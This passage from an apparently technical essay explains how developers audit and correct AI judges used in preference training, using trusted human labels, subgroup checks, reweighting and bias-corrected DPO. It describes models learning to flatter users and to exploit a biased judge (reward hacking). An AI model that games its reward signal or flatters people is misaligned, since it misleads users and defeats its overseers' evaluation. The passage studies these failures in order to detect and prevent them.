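A trusted label is one that the developer is prepared to treat as true, usually because careful people supplied it. Suppose people have labeled 400 of a model's responses, 200 as good and 200 as bad. The judge accepts 150 of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones. Its miss rate is 25%, its false-alarm rate is 30%, and $J$ is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. The standard error is

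$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{200}} \approx 0.045,$$

so a 95% interval for $J$ runs from about 0.36 to 0.54. On average, these labels are clearly better than chance.

The average can hide a group of responses where the labels are reversed. Suppose 40 of the 400 responses flatter the user:

| Responses | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | $J$ | 95% interval |
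|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.45 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Flattering | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 | −0.30 | −0.59 to −0.01 |
| Other | 142 of 180 | 46 of 180 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.62 |

A learner that can recognize flattery could learn from these labels to prefer the bad flattering responses, even though the overall $J$ looks good. With so few examples, the interval for this group is wide and only approximate. Narrowing it to ±0.10 would take about 350 labels for flattering responses alone. If a developer checks 40 groups and the true $J$ is zero in all of them, about one should still have an interval entirely below zero by chance, so a bad result is worth confirming on a fresh sample. The audit can find reversals only in groups that someone thought to check.

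The developer can also use the same labels to calculate the verifier gain from the two rates and the generator's accuracy. If they record the judge's scores as well, they can check whether a fault becomes more common as the score rises, which is Africa and Mani's condition for selection to spread the fault. The rates can also correct the judge's estimate of how often a model responds well. If the judge accepts 55% of all responses, the estimated share of good ones is (0.55 − 0.30)/0.45, or 56%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates in its estimates and has a version with different rates for different regions of a model's output.

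People can't pick out 200 bad responses before labeling them. If only 5% of responses are bad, a random sample of 400 contains about 20, which leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain by 20 points in either direction. Sampling where mistakes are likely is more efficient. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on models' internal activations to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Between 31% and 48% of its top-ranked tenth were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. The classifier was much less accurate on datasets it hadn't trained on. A developer who samples this way must give each suspicious case less weight, in proportion to how much more likely it was to be selected, or the judge will look worse than it is.

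*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that a developer with several judges usually does better using the trusted labels to adjust the whole panel's probabilities than using them to drop the less accurate judges. In one of Kohli's datasets, the best judge was right on 84.2% of items and the full panel on only 77.7%, but Kohli counted votes, which gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Calibration can correct for that.

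### The sample has to come from the current model

A judge can pass an audit on the starting model's responses and still fail on the trained model's, as in the constructed example of a judge that overrates subtle faults. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes the usual tests of fine-tuned judges and adds "future-proofing" to the properties a test should cover.

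Reweighting makes old labels partly reusable. A response the new model writes three times as often as the old model did counts three times. In the constructed example, 400 reweighted old labels are about as informative as 200 new ones after the first stage of training, and about as informative as 100 by the time the share of good responses has fallen back to where it began. Reweighting can't help with kinds of responses the old model never wrote, and a model that has learned to exploit its judge is most likely to differ from the old model by writing such responses.

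It is therefore safer to draw a new sample before each round. This can require little extra labeling. Yuan and colleagues trained M2 on 3,964 pairs that M1 had labeled, so 400 trusted labels would have required only about a tenth as many human judgments. Continuous reinforcement learning has no natural rounds, so the developer has to choose when to pause. A sensible time is when the judge's average score has risen a lot since the last audit, because the responses have then changed most in the ways the judge rewards.

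### Correcting many AI labels with a few trusted ones

Trusted labels can also go into training. Simply mixing them with AI labels works poorly if the AI labels are biased and far more numerous. A better approach is to have the judge label the trusted examples too, measure how far its labels are off, and subtract that error from the result for the larger set.

For example, suppose a judge prefers the longer of two responses in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On a separate 400 pairs that people have also labeled, the judge prefers the longer response 70% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. Subtracting this 15-point difference from the judge's 70% on the large set gives a corrected estimate of 55%. The human labels alone give the same estimate, but adding the judge's labels makes it more precise. If the judge and the people disagree on 19% of the 400 pairs, the margin of error falls from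 4.9 percentage points to 4.1, about what 560 human labels alone would give.

That is a modest saving for 10,000 AI labels. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. They found even smaller savings in practice. The limit applies to a model that evaluates itself unless it judges more accurately than it answers.

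Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the correction to direct preference optimization. Let $\ell$ be the usual training loss for a pair, $\hat z$ the judge's label and $z$ the trusted one. With $N$ AI-labeled pairs and $n$ trusted pairs, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI pairs}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{trusted pairs}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big].$$

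The weight $w_i$ adjusts for trusted pairs that came from a different model, as in the reweighting of old labels.

Xia and colleagues prove that three terms bound how far the trained model's reward falls short of the best available model's. The first shrinks as AI labels are added. The second shrinks with more trusted labels, and is smaller if the judge rarely disagrees with people. The third comes from errors in the weights and disappears if the weights are known exactly. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many trusted labels under the basic assumptions, or four times as many under stronger ones. The theorem shows how the error falls but not how large it is in practice, because the bound is divided by the smallest probability that the starting model gives to any response, which is tiny for a text of ordinary length.

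Their other method estimates how often people would prefer the new model's responses to the starting model's, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. One version of this estimate makes the best possible use of the trusted labels when the model being evaluated is fixed, AI labels are plentiful, and the judge comes close to human preferences. That guarantee doesn't extend to training a model.

The first method was tested on summaries, using a judge deliberately biased toward longer ones. The judge agreed with the trusted labels 63% of the time. The table gives the trained model's win rate against reference summaries, as evaluated by two language models.

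| Share of trusted labels | Claude Haiku: labels mixed | Claude Haiku: corrected | GPT: labels mixed | GPT: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 74.8% |
| 100% | 81.6% | – | 77.2% | – |

The correction helped in every row, though with 5% trusted labels the difference is too small to be meaningful when GPT is the evaluator. With Haiku as the evaluator, the correction closed between 17% and 41% of the gap to training on trusted labels alone. However, Haiku also supplied the trusted labels, as a stand-in for people, and a sentiment classifier supplied them in a third task. These experiments show that a few labels from one model can correct the bias of another, but the method still needs testing with human preferences. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion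 Models* (2026) applies the same idea to image generators and reports the largest gains where the synthetic labels were furthest from human preferences.

### How good a selector has to be

Instead of correcting bad labels, a developer can discard them. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask how reliable the selector must be. Let $p$ be the share of generated examples that are wrong. The selector keeps a correct example with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones in the selected data when $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which is the same as

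$$p < p_* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}.$$

With unlimited data, a simple classifier provably becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold and learns the exact opposite of the truth above it.

The judge in the audit had $\phi = 0.75$ and $\psi = 0.30$, so $p_*$ is 0.71, meaning the generator could be wrong up to 71% of the time before most of the selected data became wrong. On flattering responses, $p_*$ is only 0.36, whereas a selector with a positive $J$ always has a $p_*$ above one half. The theorem's all-or-nothing result depends on a learner too simple to treat groups of examples differently. A language model could learn the truth from most of the data and the opposite of the truth from the flattering responses.

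Feng and colleagues tested the threshold on a small network that computes eigenvalues, numbers that characterize a matrix. It got 20.2% of them right to within 1%. When it kept 50 candidate answers, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the one it gave the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time. The model often produced a right answer without giving it the highest probability, so sharpening would not have helped.

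They then trained new networks on up to 10 million of the generator's answers. Without selection, the new network was worse than the generator. With a perfect selector, accuracy nearly doubled. The new network began to outperform the generator at a $p_*$ of about 0.65, which a selector can reach by keeping every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones. The theory would have put the threshold closer to 0.80, the generator's error rate, so a weaker selector was enough in practice.

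A more capable model isn't always a better selector. Feng and colleagues compared Llama-2 and Llama-3 as selectors of news summaries written by Llama-2. Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself. Each model kept the summaries it assigned the highest probability. Training on Llama-2's choices produced a better model than the generator, while Llama-3's choices were about as useful as a random selection. The measured $p_*$ predicted this before any training. However, self-selection could draw on new information, because the summaries covered articles that the generator hadn't trained on. The study also measured quality only by word overlap with human-written summaries.

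With a weak selector, training on more data can hurt. In one of their simulations, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more, probably because random errors had averaged out by then and the selector's systematic errors did not yet dominate. Yi, Liu and colleagues, in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, extend the analysis to repeated rounds of training. They find that an external verifier, such as a person or a better model, can prevent collapse by adding information.

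### When the trusted labels are in doubt

Anyone can check the trusted labels for eigenvalues by computing the answer, but the trusted labels for questions about values are human judgments, which Liu and colleagues describe as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next.

Independent mistakes by annotators make a judge look worse than it is. If good and bad responses are equally common and annotators are right 85% of the time on both, the measured $J$ is the judge's true $J$ multiplied by the annotators' $J$ of 0.7. A judge with a true $J$ of 0.60 would have a measured $J$ of 0.42. This error is fairly harmless because it makes the developer too cautious.

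Shared mistakes are worse because if annotators and judge both favor flattering responses, the audit counts their agreement as accuracy, just as the three-labeler method did with a copy. People are at least more independent of one another than models are by Kohli's measure, under which human annotators on the same three datasets were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. Annotators who work slowly, check facts or see what happened after a user followed the advice would have a better chance of catching what the judge misses, for the same reason that a reference answer can help a judge.

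People's choices can also differ from what they would want on reflection. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tries to correct for this during training by adjusting how strongly each preference counts as evidence of what the person values. The trained model chose the more rational response more often than the original model, even when many of the training preferences were biased. But someone had to decide which preferences were biased, and that human judgment could be biased too.

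Sometimes there is no mistake to correct because people disagree. Kohli used the majority answer of 100 annotators as the truth, so on an item split 51 to 49, a judge that sided with the 49 was counted as wrong. For contested questions, it makes more sense to compare the judge's probability with the share of people who chose each response. A judge that gives 0.95 to a response that 60% of people prefer is overconfident, even though it picked the majority's choice. The developer can also calculate $J$ separately for different groups of annotators. A value of 0.6 for one group and 0.1 for another would mean that the labels mostly reflect the first group's preferences. Whether that is acceptable depends on whom the assistant is meant to serve, and the developer can't determine that from the labels.

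The standards for a good answer can also change. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, the older human labels had rewarded evasive answers, but the developers had since come to want non-evasive ones. An audit against those labels would have penalized a judge for preferring the non-evasive answers.
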